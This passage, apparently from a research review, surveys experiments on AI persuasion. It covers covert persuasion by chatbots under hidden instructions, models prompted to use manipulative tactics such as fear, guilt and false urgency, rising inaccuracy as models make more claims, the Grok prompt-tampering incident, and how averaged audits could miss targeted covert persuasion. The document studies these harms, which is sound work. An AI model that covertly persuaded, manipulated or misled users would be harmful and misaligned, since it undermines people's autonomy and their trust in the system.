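Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, reported what looks like a far larger effect. They had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, and gave some of the opponents details such as the participant's age, education and politics. Participants who debated GPT-4 when it had those details had 81% higher odds (interval 26% to 161%) of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than those who debated a human who lacked them.

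Much of the conflict arises because the studies made different comparisons. The 81% figure reflects two changes at once, from a human to an AI and from no personal data to some. GPT-4 without the data had no statistically clear advantage over humans, but that doesn't establish that it was less persuasive than GPT-4 with the data. The UK experiments isolated the effect of personalization by switching it on and off for the same models, and they had many more participants.

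Reporting the debate result as odds also makes it look bigger. If the starting share is 50%, odds that are 81% higher raise it to 64%. That is a rise of 14 percentage points, which still isn't comparable with points on the UK scale. The UK estimate of less than half a point is the better guide to how much personal data adds to a conversation with AI.

### Are the facts doing the work?

To count claims, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o extract every fact-checkable statement from the conversations, 466,769 in all. Two professional fact-checkers did the same for 198 messages, and their average count correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87.

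Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion. The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, though its interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99. In a separate analysis of every combination of model, training, prompt and personalization, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasion. This would help explain why speed matters, since a model can produce twenty relevant claims in a few minutes and hardly any human can. It also fits the finding in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that models lost their lead over coached debaters when the models had to write at human speed and length.

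But the researchers randomly assigned prompts, not numbers of claims. An instruction to present evidence may also make replies longer, more confident or better organized, and any of those changes could make them more persuasive. Making more claims is evidently not enough, since models told to stress that other people agree made nearly three times as many claims as models with the basic prompt but were slightly less persuasive.

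Chen, Kalla and Le looked for the same link inside individual conversations. They had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies and compared the ratings with how much each person's views changed. Explicit sources and numbers had no detectable association with persuasion. Calls to action, such as suggesting that someone phone their state representative, had the strongest association. These results don't prove that facts fail to persuade either, because the person's reaction may shape the strategy. A model may suggest the phone call only once someone has started to agree, and a sceptic may ask for more evidence.

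Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, came closer to a causal test by forbidding a chatbot to use facts. Their models argued for candidates in elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. The UK models moved people who initially disagreed with them by 15.2 points on average, so opinions about a famous candidate may be harder to shift than opinions about a policy.

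Lin and colleagues' chatbots were less persuasive when they were barred from using facts. Chen, Kalla and Le object that such a ban may make a model worse at conversation generally. If so, the drop in persuasiveness would not measure the value of facts. A better test would randomly vary the number of claims while keeping length and tone the same. Facts plausibly help to change stated opinions, but how much they help is not yet known. The next section covers evidence that they don't drive action.

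### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to score each claim from 0 to 100, and counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate. By that standard, 81% of all claims were accurate. The table compares the information prompt with the average of the other seven prompts in the third experiment.

| Model | Claims per conversation: other prompts → information prompt | Accurate claims: other → information | Persuasion in points: other → information |
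|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% | 8.5 → 10.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% | 10.5 → 15.5 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% | 11.8 → 15.4 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% | 9.0 → 11.8 |

With the information prompt, every model made more claims, persuaded people more and got a larger share of its claims wrong, even though the prompt asked for high-quality evidence. For the March version of GPT-4o, the figures imply that inaccurate claims rose from about two per conversation to more than ten. Grok-3 made the most claims and was the least accurate, but it was less persuasive than GPT-4.5.

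There was a similar trade-off in post-training. The reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, and the March version of GPT-4o was 12.5 points less accurate than the August version. But greater persuasiveness did not always come with lower accuracy. Among the open models with identical post-training, larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate. Imitation training raised accuracy by 4.9 points without making the models less persuasive.

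The accuracy scores should be treated with some caution. The August version of GPT-4o scored 80% in the second experiment and 89% in the third, and GPT-4.5 rose from 70% to 81%. Both experiments used the same set of issues and were only weeks apart, so a change in procedure may have shifted the scores. Comparisons within one experiment are safer, including the surprising result that GPT-3.5, a model more than two years older, was 13 points more accurate than GPT-4.5. The human fact-checkers also reviewed messages from only one version of GPT-4o, so their checks are weak support for the scores of Grok-3 or GPT-4.5.

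Lin and colleagues also found that, in all three countries where they ran election experiments, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than models arguing for their opponents. An audit that tests a model on only one side of a political argument could therefore give a poor estimate of its accuracy on the other.

To estimate how much a determined campaign could shift opinion, Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, based on the AI model, prompt, training and personalization. These conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. The average across all conversations was 9.4 points. The selected conversations averaged 22.5 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across all conversations.

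### Does falsehood itself persuade?

False claims might help a model persuade people, or they might be a by-product of making many claims. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling the largest Llama model to use made-up information. Compared with the ordinary information prompt, the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, and the model was 0.7 points less persuasive, a difference that could be due to chance. This is a weak test because the instruction barely changed how often the model was wrong.

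They also related the average persuasion in each condition to the total number of claims, *N*, and the number of inaccurate ones, *F*:

**persuasion = *a* + *bN* + *cF***

The total includes the inaccurate claims, so an accurate claim is associated with a change of *b* points and an inaccurate one with a change of *b* + *c*. In the third experiment, *b* was 0.31 and *c* was −0.30, so an accurate claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion and an inaccurate one with almost no change. *c* was not clearly positive in any experiment.

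These results are also correlations. In part of the first experiment, *c* was as low as −3.45, probably because the smallest models there were bad at both facts and arguing. Neither test found evidence that false claims make a model more persuasive. A developer might therefore be able to remove many of them without losing much persuasion, though the experiments didn't test this.

Falsehoods that add nothing to persuasion can still harm the public. The researchers asked participants how much they agreed with a policy, but not which of the claims they now believed. Someone could reject the model's argument about immigration and still remember an invented crime figure.

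## Whether opinion changes carry over to actions and ordinary use

So far, these experiments have measured only answers to survey questions. But a person can come to agree with a policy without acting on it, and someone who has agreed for years may need only a push to act. Participants were also paid to sit through a political argument, which few people ask a chatbot for in ordinary life.

### Signing a real petition

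Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, gave people a real petition to sign. They ran two studies with UK adults on Prolific, one in September 2025 with 8,000 participants and one in March 2026 with 9,950. Some people took part in both, so there were 14,779 different participants. Each study used eight petitions from campaign groups, on subjects such as electoral reform, child poverty and the treatment of pigs.

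Participants chatted for about seven minutes with a model whose system prompt instructed it to get them to sign without revealing that aim. The control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic, such as recycling. Everyone could then sign by entering a name and email address, agreeing to receive emails from the campaign group and clicking a button. The researchers counted only people who completed every step.

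The persuasive conversation raised the share of participants who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. It had less effect on raising money. In the first study, participants could donate some of a bonus of between 50p and £4, and those who had the persuasive conversation gave 8p more on average. They also clicked a button slightly more often in a dull task that earned the campaign group 3p per click, but this difference was not statistically clear when the researchers excluded the child poverty petition. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found that models raised more real donations than professional canvassers, but notes that results may differ for large or recurring donations and for the choice of a candidate.

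The petition result is good evidence that a chatbot can get people to act. It doesn't show how much of the effect depends on conversation, because no group read a short written appeal instead. Hackenburg and colleagues compared their results with other petition experiments, including some with face-to-face canvassers, and found effects of similar size or larger. Those experiments differ a lot from one another, so the comparison is rough.

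Better persuasion strategies probably don't explain all of the rise from 12.8 to 19.7 points either. Both studies used a prompt that told the model to present facts about the issue, and that prompt's effect rose from about 12 points to 16.2. The second study also used newer models and some different petitions, which may account for much of the increase.

### Changing minds and mobilizing supporters

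Researchers can keep using surveys as a stand-in for behaviour if the chatbots that change opinions most are also the best at getting people to act. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by comparing versions of the chatbot. Their first study combined five models with three kinds of persuasive conversation. For each of the 15 combinations, they estimated the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second study, it was 0.18.

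Both correlations are close to zero, but they are based on only 15 and eight data points. The standard formula gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.47 to 0.55 for the first and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second, so even a strong positive relationship is possible. Each data point is also an estimate, from only about 430 people in the first study, and noise in the estimates pulls a correlation towards zero. In the second study, the effects on signing ranged only from 16.2 to 23.7 points, and so narrow a range makes a correlation harder to detect.

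The results for individual prompts are more convincing because the researchers assigned the prompts at random. In the first study, the prompt to present facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random mix of other prompts. But their effects on signing were nearly the same, at about 12 points for the fact-based prompt and 13 for the mix. In the second study, the fact-based prompt was among the best for changing opinions but came last for signing. The prompt that let the model choose among all the strategies had the largest effect on signing, followed by one that had the model help people plan when and how they would act.

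Hackenburg and colleagues explain this using political science's distinction between persuading people who disagree and mobilizing people who already agree. When they split participants by starting view, the change in opinion came mainly from people who hadn't supported the petition, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who had. Someone who already wants more protection for trees may simply not have heard of the petition, while a sceptic may become more sympathetic and still not want to sign.

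This would explain why facts help with one task and not the other, since supporters don't need convincing. The researchers also checked whether supporters had no room left on the scale to show a change in opinion, and concluded that this didn't account for the pattern. The split by starting view was exploratory, though, so it needs repeating.

The correlations compare versions of a chatbot, not individual people, so they don't show that people who change their minds fail to act on their new opinions. But they suggest that an opinion survey could miss a chatbot that is unremarkable at changing people's minds but very good at getting one side's supporters to turn out. How far this applies to voting is uncertain, because voting can take an afternoon, while signing a petition takes a minute.

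Other experiments have also found that beliefs and actions don't always change together. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans and randomly gave some of them a conversation of up to five minutes with an AI assistant about inflation and their finances. The assistant generally recommended spending less. Its advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but their understanding of economics stayed largely the same.

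In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), models argued for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. The models could shift belief substantially in both directions. But only the arguments against a theory had a large effect on the mock social media posts that participants wrote. Nobody published these posts, so they are weaker evidence about behaviour than a signature on a real petition.

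### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

In all these experiments, the researchers made sure the conversation took place. Velez and colleagues wanted to know what happens when users choose what to talk about, so they built their own chatbot service and ran it for three months.

1. *Recruit.* They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled.
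2. *Build familiarity.* For four weeks, participants used the service for tasks such as planning a trip. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5 and had the usual features, including web search and voice. Average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.
3. *Assign at random.* The researchers divided 3,160 active participants into three groups. A group of 1,422 got the covertly persuasive chatbot, 1,106 got an ordinary one, and 632 got an ordinary one followed by a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.
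4. *Persuade covertly.* For eight weeks, a hidden instruction told the first group's chatbot to argue against each person's view of universal basic income. It was to do so in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted naturally.
5. *Measure.* Everyone answered three questions about basic income. The third group then had its open conversation while the others chatted about autumn, and everyone answered again.

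Covert persuasion had about a tenth of the open conversation's effect (0.034 standard deviations against 0.36, or 1 percentage point against 21 as a yes/no vote). The covert effect is only just distinguishable from zero, with a 95% interval from almost exactly zero to 0.069. It counts as statistically significant because the researchers had committed in advance to testing only for movement in the intended direction (a one-sided test).

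The models themselves weren't weak persuaders, as other tests by Velez and colleagues show.

| What participants experienced | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion about basic income | 0.034 |
| A hidden instruction to defend social media, with participants paid to discuss it | 0.17 |
| One open conversation about basic income, in the same trial | 0.36 |
| One open conversation about basic income, on Prolific, with DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.56 |
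| One open conversation about basic income, on Prolific, with Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.82 |

The social media result comes from a pilot during the familiarization period. It used the same service and another hidden instruction, but the researchers paid people to raise the subject. The effect was five times as large as in the main trial, although the comparison is imperfect because the subjects differed. It had fallen to 0.10 three weeks later and was no longer detectable after nine. One belief was slower to recover, and eight weeks after the pilot, participants who had used the biased chatbot were still less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful.

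### How many people the message reached

Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because it fits into conversations about jobs and money. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on their service, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. They expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the subject, but only a third had after five weeks.

The researchers then added an economics story to the daily news digest of every user in all three groups and put suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to 60% of the covert group. They estimate that reaching 60% at the earlier pace would have taken 11 more weeks.

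The earlier figure of 0.057 standard deviations per person reached (0.034 divided by 0.60) assumes that the hidden instruction had no effect on the other 40%. This assumption could be wrong if, for example, a model told to support basic income also described welfare or automation differently without naming the policy. Some of the 0.034 would then come from people counted as unreached, and 0.057 would be too high.

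Velez and colleagues use a stricter definition of reach, which counts people only if the chatbot argued the assigned side in at least one of their conversations, because some mentions were too hedged to qualify. They divide the effect by 51%, the increase in the share of people reached in this sense. That gives 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of an open conversation.

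Limited reach therefore explains a factor of about two in the tenfold gap. The mentions were also short, which probably explains much of the rest. Sentences that named basic income totalled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat.

The lasting gap between the open and covert effects could be much narrower than tenfold. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas a covert mention might have come weeks before the final survey, leaving time for its effect to fade. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before that survey, the covert effect was 0.099, or about 0.14 per person reached. These figures are only suggestive because the people weren't a random group. But if the open conversation's effect had faded at the rate seen in the earlier UK experiments, it would also have been about 0.14 after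 a month. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks later but dropped it because the first effect was so small.

It is also unclear whether more frequent mentions would have worked better. Using conversations from before the trial, the researchers predicted how many openings each person would give the chatbot. The top third had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average and the bottom third 0.78, yet the top third didn't change their minds more. This is only weak evidence against repetition, because if every persuasive conversation had the same effect, the two groups should have differed by only about 0.03 standard deviations, too little for this trial to detect.

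The low exposure was partly due to the chatbot's instruction to be discreet. By one automated count, each participant had about 18 conversations during the trial that gave the chatbot an opening to bring up basic income, and it did so in roughly one in nine.

### From users to votes

The chain from a study to a population shows how much depends on reach. Suppose a campaign gets 2% of a chatbot's users into an open conversation about a ballot proposal. The conversation moves those users by 21 percentage points, as in the trial, and 40% of the change lasts until the vote:

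**2% × 21 points × 40% ≈ 0.17 points**

Among 10 million users who all vote, that is about 17,000 people. If they switch from "no" to "yes", the margin changes by twice that number, or about 34,000 votes. Some elections, though not most, are close enough for that to change the result.

A company that controls the chatbot doesn't have to recruit anyone, because it can change the instructions for every user at once. If each user shifted by 1 point, as the trial estimated, and the same 40% of the effect lasted, covert persuasion would shift the vote by 0.4 points, more than twice as much as the open campaign. On these figures, the open campaign would have the larger effect only if more than about 5% of users took part. The threshold is about 9% on the more precise measure, in standard deviations. Chen and colleagues recruited less than 1% with paid advertisements.

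These numbers are rough, since the interval for the 1-point estimate includes zero. A real company would also presumably argue for the same position with everyone, while the trial's chatbot argued against whatever each person already thought. Supporters of basic income outnumbered opponents by almost two to one, so a company promoting the policy would have had only about a third of users to win over. Even so, a small effect per user could have a large effect on an election.

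### Do survey experiments overstate the risk?

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the threat that persuasive chatbots pose to democracy. Others have reached similar conclusions by argument. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* points out that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while highly persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, considers it harder to get someone's attention than to persuade them. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news however widely they use AI.

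People may also dislike being approached by a chatbot. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 3,600 people in the US and UK to judge a description of campaign outreach, randomly varying whether it aimed to inform or persuade and whether people would talk to a human or a chatbot. Respondents rated the chatbot as less acceptable and more threatening to their autonomy, and thought less of the organization behind it. But the penalty for using AI appeared on five of the six outcomes and not on willingness to take part, which bears most directly on exposure. Respondents were also judging a description rather than answering a real message.

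The trial is the best evidence of the three kinds, because it measured exposure as people used a chatbot over weeks. Its conclusion applies to the average user who isn't looking for a political conversation. The trial's design probably made persuasion easier than it would normally be. Politicians seldom discuss basic income, so many people have no settled view of it, and opinions about abortion or a presidential candidate should be harder to change. The researchers also paid participants $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, which created more chances to persuade them than ordinary use would.

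Other features of the study also made persuasion harder. Participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which may have put them on guard. The chatbot followed a restrained instruction and had no extra training in persuasion, although the earlier UK experiments found that such training can increase a model's effect. A company willing to retrain its model and accept more complaints might achieve a larger effect than the researchers did.

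The conclusion is weakest for users who bring up politics themselves. A survey experiment reasonably approximates what might happen to them, because they have already started the conversation. They are a small group, since only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting. Velez and colleagues reply that these users are probably the most politically engaged and so the hardest to persuade. That is plausible, but their trial didn't test it.

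Campaigns can also raise the subject with voters themselves. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that American campaigns are experimenting with AI text messages to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. This outreach resembles the open conversation more than the covert one, and the main question is how many people reply. Its net effect also depends on what it replaces. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes that researchers still need to find out how often AI persuasion replaces persuasion that people would have encountered anyway.

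Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that the persuasive power found in studies doesn't carry over to the real world, because there is no sign of it there. The trial gives some support to this view. But a shift of 0.17 points would be undetectable in an election result, because the weather or a late scandal could change the result by more. The lack of visible effects is therefore good evidence against enormous effects, but weak evidence against effects of the size calculated above.

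### Whether anyone would notice

A company that tampered with its chatbot would also risk losing users. In the trial, people with the covert chatbot rated it slightly more biased and slightly more likely to be trying to persuade them, each by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted it about as much as the control group trusted theirs, and sent about as many messages. Because participants were paid weekly, message counts are a poor guide to whether they would have stopped using it.

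Users would probably like more forceful persuasion less. Velez and colleagues took 437 opening messages from covert conversations and generated a new reply to each under the openly persuasive instruction. A model trained to predict which replies users prefer scored the covert reply higher than the openly persuasive one in 67% of pairs.

An altered chatbot has already reached the public at least once. Early on 14 May 2025, someone at Elon Musk's company xAI changed the instructions of its chatbot Grok, which answers users on the social network X. Grok then began replying to unrelated questions by bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, an allegation that the country's government strongly denies. When a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, Grok supplied them and then discussed attacks on white farmers, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?*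 (2025). Newsday (2025) reports similar replies to a question about a streaming service and a photograph from a dog show.

Users noticed within hours, and the replies appeared to have stopped by the next day. xAI blamed an employee's unauthorized change, promised stricter reviews and began publishing Grok's system prompts. It had also blamed an employee in February, after Grok received instructions to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump.

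The episode shows that a single change can put a political message in front of a very large audience without warning. It is much weaker evidence that users will notice such changes, because this one was so clumsy. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, told reporters that whoever made the change had apparently caused the answer to appear far more often than intended. A version that mentioned South Africa only when someone asked about farming or crime might have lasted much longer, and the known cases leave out any such tampering that nobody noticed.

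Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could catch subtler changes by repeatedly asking a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers become more political. That should work against a company that pushes all its users in the same direction. Their own chatbot would have been harder to catch because it argued for basic income with some people and against it with others. An auditor who averaged its answers across accounts might have found them balanced.

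## Testing for harmful manipulation

The experiments described so far count a change of mind as a success regardless of how the model caused it, so a chatbot that explains a policy honestly can get the same score as one that frightens people into agreeing. Tests for harmful manipulation also cover the methods a model uses.

### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Google's tests use definitions from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024). The paper treats persuasion as influence that a person can, at least in theory, resist, and distinguishes several related terms.

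- *Rational persuasion* gives someone relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence.
- *Manipulation* exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to weaken a person's control over their own decision.
- *Deception* is the kind of manipulation that works by creating a false belief.
- *Coercion* falls outside persuasion because it leaves no real choice, as with a threat of violence.

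People can manipulate without lying, for example by playing on a friend's guilt. Many conversations mix honest and manipulative methods. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and also shames a client about their body. An assessor therefore has to look for particular tactics within a conversation instead of labelling the whole conversation honest or manipulative.

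Manipulation can cause two kinds of harm. Process harm is damage to a person's reasoning or autonomy, while outcome harm leaves that person or someone else worse off. Either can occur alone. A chatbot that scares someone into taking a medicine they need causes process harm but possibly no outcome harm. Honest advice can cause outcome harm without process harm, for example when good arguments persuade someone to cook a nutritious meal for a child, and neither the adviser nor the cook knows that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

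A model's effects on users are hard to judge before release because they depend so much on the person. Advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. Manipulative tactics are visible in a transcript, so a developer can count them at any time. If these tactics reliably predicted whether people change their minds, counting them could replace expensive human trials.

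### Three groups and a bonus to spend

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested whether manipulative tactics predict changes of mind. They ran nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, finance and health. They measured propensity, which is how often the model used manipulative tactics, and efficacy, which is how often people changed their beliefs or actions afterwards.

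They randomly divided participants into three groups of roughly equal size:

- In the *told to manipulate* group, the system prompt gave the model a covert goal, such as winning support for police use of live facial recognition, and instructed it to use particular manipulative tactics.
- In the *covert goal only* group, the prompt gave the model a goal but no tactics, and told it not to invent information or deceive anyone.
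- In the *cards* group, people read flip cards that favoured one side and had no contact with the model.

Conversations lasted at least five exchanges. The cards were also one-sided, so the study compares the model with slanted text rather than with no persuasion.

Participants gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after. Those who started neutral or leaning towards the model's side counted as having a strengthened belief if they moved at least half the remaining distance to that end of the scale, for instance from 60 to 80. Those who started on the other side counted as having flipped if they crossed the midpoint. These thresholds make the results easy to report but discard a lot of information. For example, a move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip, but a move from 10 to 45 does not.

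Participants then decided what to do with what they believed was a small sum of real money. In the policy studies, they could donate part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group. In finance, they could invest an extra dollar in the mix of funds they had just chosen, with a chance of doubling it or losing half. In health, they could give up part of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement. Each topic also had a task that cost nothing, either signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser.

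The table gives the share of each group with each outcome, calculated from the study's counts. The brackets show odds ratios relative to the cards.

| Outcome | Cards | Covert goal only | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% (1.39) | 56% (1.46) |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% (1.83) | 49% (2.10) |
| Policy: agreed to sign petition | 34% | 39% (1.25) | 40% (1.34) |
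| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% (1.25) | 15% (1.25) |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% (3.53) | 49% (4.76) |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% (3.05) | 65% (3.44) |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% (1.16) | 20% (1.20) |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% (1.38) | 62% (1.52) |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% (0.73) | 59% (1.04) |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42) |
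| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% (1.05) | 21% (1.07) |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% (1.02) | 11% (1.16) |

In the policy studies, both versions of the model were clearly better than the cards at changing beliefs and getting people to sign, but not at getting them to donate. In finance, both were better at changing beliefs and getting people to invest. The largest odds ratio, 4.76, corresponds to a rise from 17% to 49%, or about three times as many people.

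Some of the actions are doubtful signs of harm. The study counts a request for a professional adviser as a success for the model, but consulting one would be wise for someone a chatbot had talked into a risky fund. The investment task measured whether people backed their own final choice of funds, and the conversation may have made some of them more confident in a choice that the model had argued against.

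### More manipulation, similar results

Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight manipulative cues: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning an outside group, casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user, casting doubt on the user's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. They counted the cues only in the policy conversations. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model had been told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only a covert goal.

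Manipulation was therefore more than three times as common in one group as in the other, but its success differed clearly in only three of the twelve comparisons: the strengthening of beliefs in finance and both belief measures in health. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the frequency of manipulative cues doesn't consistently predict their success, so an assessor has to measure both.

The group that got the manipulative instruction was ahead on eleven of the twelve outcomes and level on the other. These outcomes aren't independent, since the same people supplied several of them, but the pattern suggests that the instruction gave a small advantage that individual tests couldn't detect. For flipped beliefs about policy, the gap was about 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly −3 to 10.

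The study also lacks a group that talked to an openly persuasive, honest model. Akbulut and colleagues describe rational persuasion as having transparent goals, but both versions of their model hid their goals. The comparison therefore shows what extra manipulative tactics add to covert persuasion, but not how manipulation compares with an honest argument.

Individual cues had mixed associations with the outcomes. People changed their beliefs less often in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more often when the model maligned an outside group or raised doubt about the user's environment. These are correlations, not corrected for the number of cues tested, and a model may appeal to fear because the user is already resisting.

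Users' impressions were of little help in detecting manipulation. In the policy studies, people rated the version told to manipulate as slightly less balanced (3.50 out of 5, compared with 3.70) but equally helpful.

### Weak results in health and differences in India

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the study, reports that the model was least effective at manipulating people about health. This is correct relative to the cards, but in large part because the cards themselves strengthened beliefs far more often in health than in finance. When told to manipulate, the model strengthened beliefs in 59% of eligible people in health and 49% in finance, compared with 58% and 17% for the cards.

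The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they took the form of product reviews. In one, an imaginary customer reported being "out cold in 15 minutes" after taking a sleeping tablet. The finance cards gave analysts' opinions about funds. Because the cards differed in strength, the odds ratios alone can't show which subject is safest.

But the model did seem to argue worse about health. In the group with only a covert goal, participants rated its knowledge 2.78 out of 5 in health, compared with 4.06 in finance and 4.32 in policy, and found it more repetitive in health. It was also worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs about supplements. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safeguards on health topics may have kept the model close to the information in its prompt.

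Results in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while UK and US results differed from each other in 5 of 12. Indian participants were more willing to act or pay in the policy and health studies, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues infer that findings about manipulation in one country may not hold in another.

It is plausible that AI manipulation works differently in India, but their tests are weak evidence for this because they combine all three groups, including the people who only read cards. Indian participants may simply have been more willing to sign petitions and spend a bonus, whether or not AI was involved. The policies, some of the funds and the size of the bonuses also varied by country. To show that AI manipulation works differently in India, researchers would have to measure the difference in results between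 the model and the cards in each country, then compare those differences.

### Using a model to detect manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues had a language model judge whether each reply contained a manipulative cue, because thousands of conversations produced too many replies for people to read. They first tested the model on clear examples labelled by university experts in manipulation and influence. On these examples, it was right 94.8% of the time and found 93.8% of the cues.

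The judge did much worse on a harder set of replies that an earlier version of it had flagged. It agreed with human raters only 57.3% of the time, and the raters found no cue in about 30% of the replies it flagged. The set has no obviously innocent replies, so these results overstate the judge's error rate in ordinary conversations.

The raters weren't a firm standard either. When experts labelled a small sample of the hard cases, their agreement with the judge was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement with ordinary raters was slightly below zero. Akbulut and colleagues think this suggests that the judge has learned something closer to the experts' idea of manipulation. That may be so, but 0.15 is very low, and the results mainly show that people don't agree about borderline cases. For example, an argument against facial recognition will naturally mention wrongful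 arrests, and someone has to decide whether it exaggerates the danger.

The gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is probably too large for such errors to explain. The exact percentages are less reliable, especially the lower one, because a few false alarms make more difference when real cues are rare.

### Invented products and real harm

The researchers invented the funds, supplements and campaign groups because it would be unethical to talk people into real losses. Each choice gave participants a trade-off, such as a sleeping tablet that works quickly but leaves some users groggy, so neither option was a mistake for everyone. The study therefore measures whether people moved in the direction the model was steering them, but can't establish that they ended up worse off.

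It is probably also easier to change someone's mind about an invented product. Participants had no existing preference among funds they had just heard of, and they had to stay in the browser window, so they couldn't look anything up or ask a friend. But the experiment could also understate the risk, because a dishonest operator could keep working on someone for months and use what it knew about them. King notes that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

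The topics were also fairly impersonal, and Akbulut and colleagues list companionship, romance and mental health among the areas still to test. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, ran a smaller randomized experiment with 233 people that included emotional decisions, such as how to resolve a conflict. A later section covers flattery and emotional appeals by companion chatbots.

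### Whether a model will try

Researchers can't ethically test whether a chatbot could recruit someone to a terrorist group, but they can test whether it would try. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm et al., 2025), a paper from several universities and the AI safety research organization FAR.AI, introduced the Attempt-to-Persuade evaluation for this purpose. The evaluation uses 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and acts that almost everyone considers wrong, such as mass murder and human trafficking.

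1. A system prompt tells the model under test to persuade a user of one of the statements.
2. Another model, GPT-4o, plays the user. It starts with a belief between 0 and 20 on a 100-point scale, so it always begins by disagreeing.
3. The two exchange messages for three rounds.
4. GPT-4o mini checks each reply for a refusal, and GPT-4o decides whether the reply tried to persuade.

An attempt is any content that appears meant to shape someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions, whether or not it succeeds. This is broader than El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulation. For example, a calm, factual case for a harmful act would count as an attempt but might contain none of the eight manipulative cues.

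Three researchers checked the judge by labelling a sample of messages, excluding obvious refusals. The judge matched their majority verdict 84% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for agreement by luck:

**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

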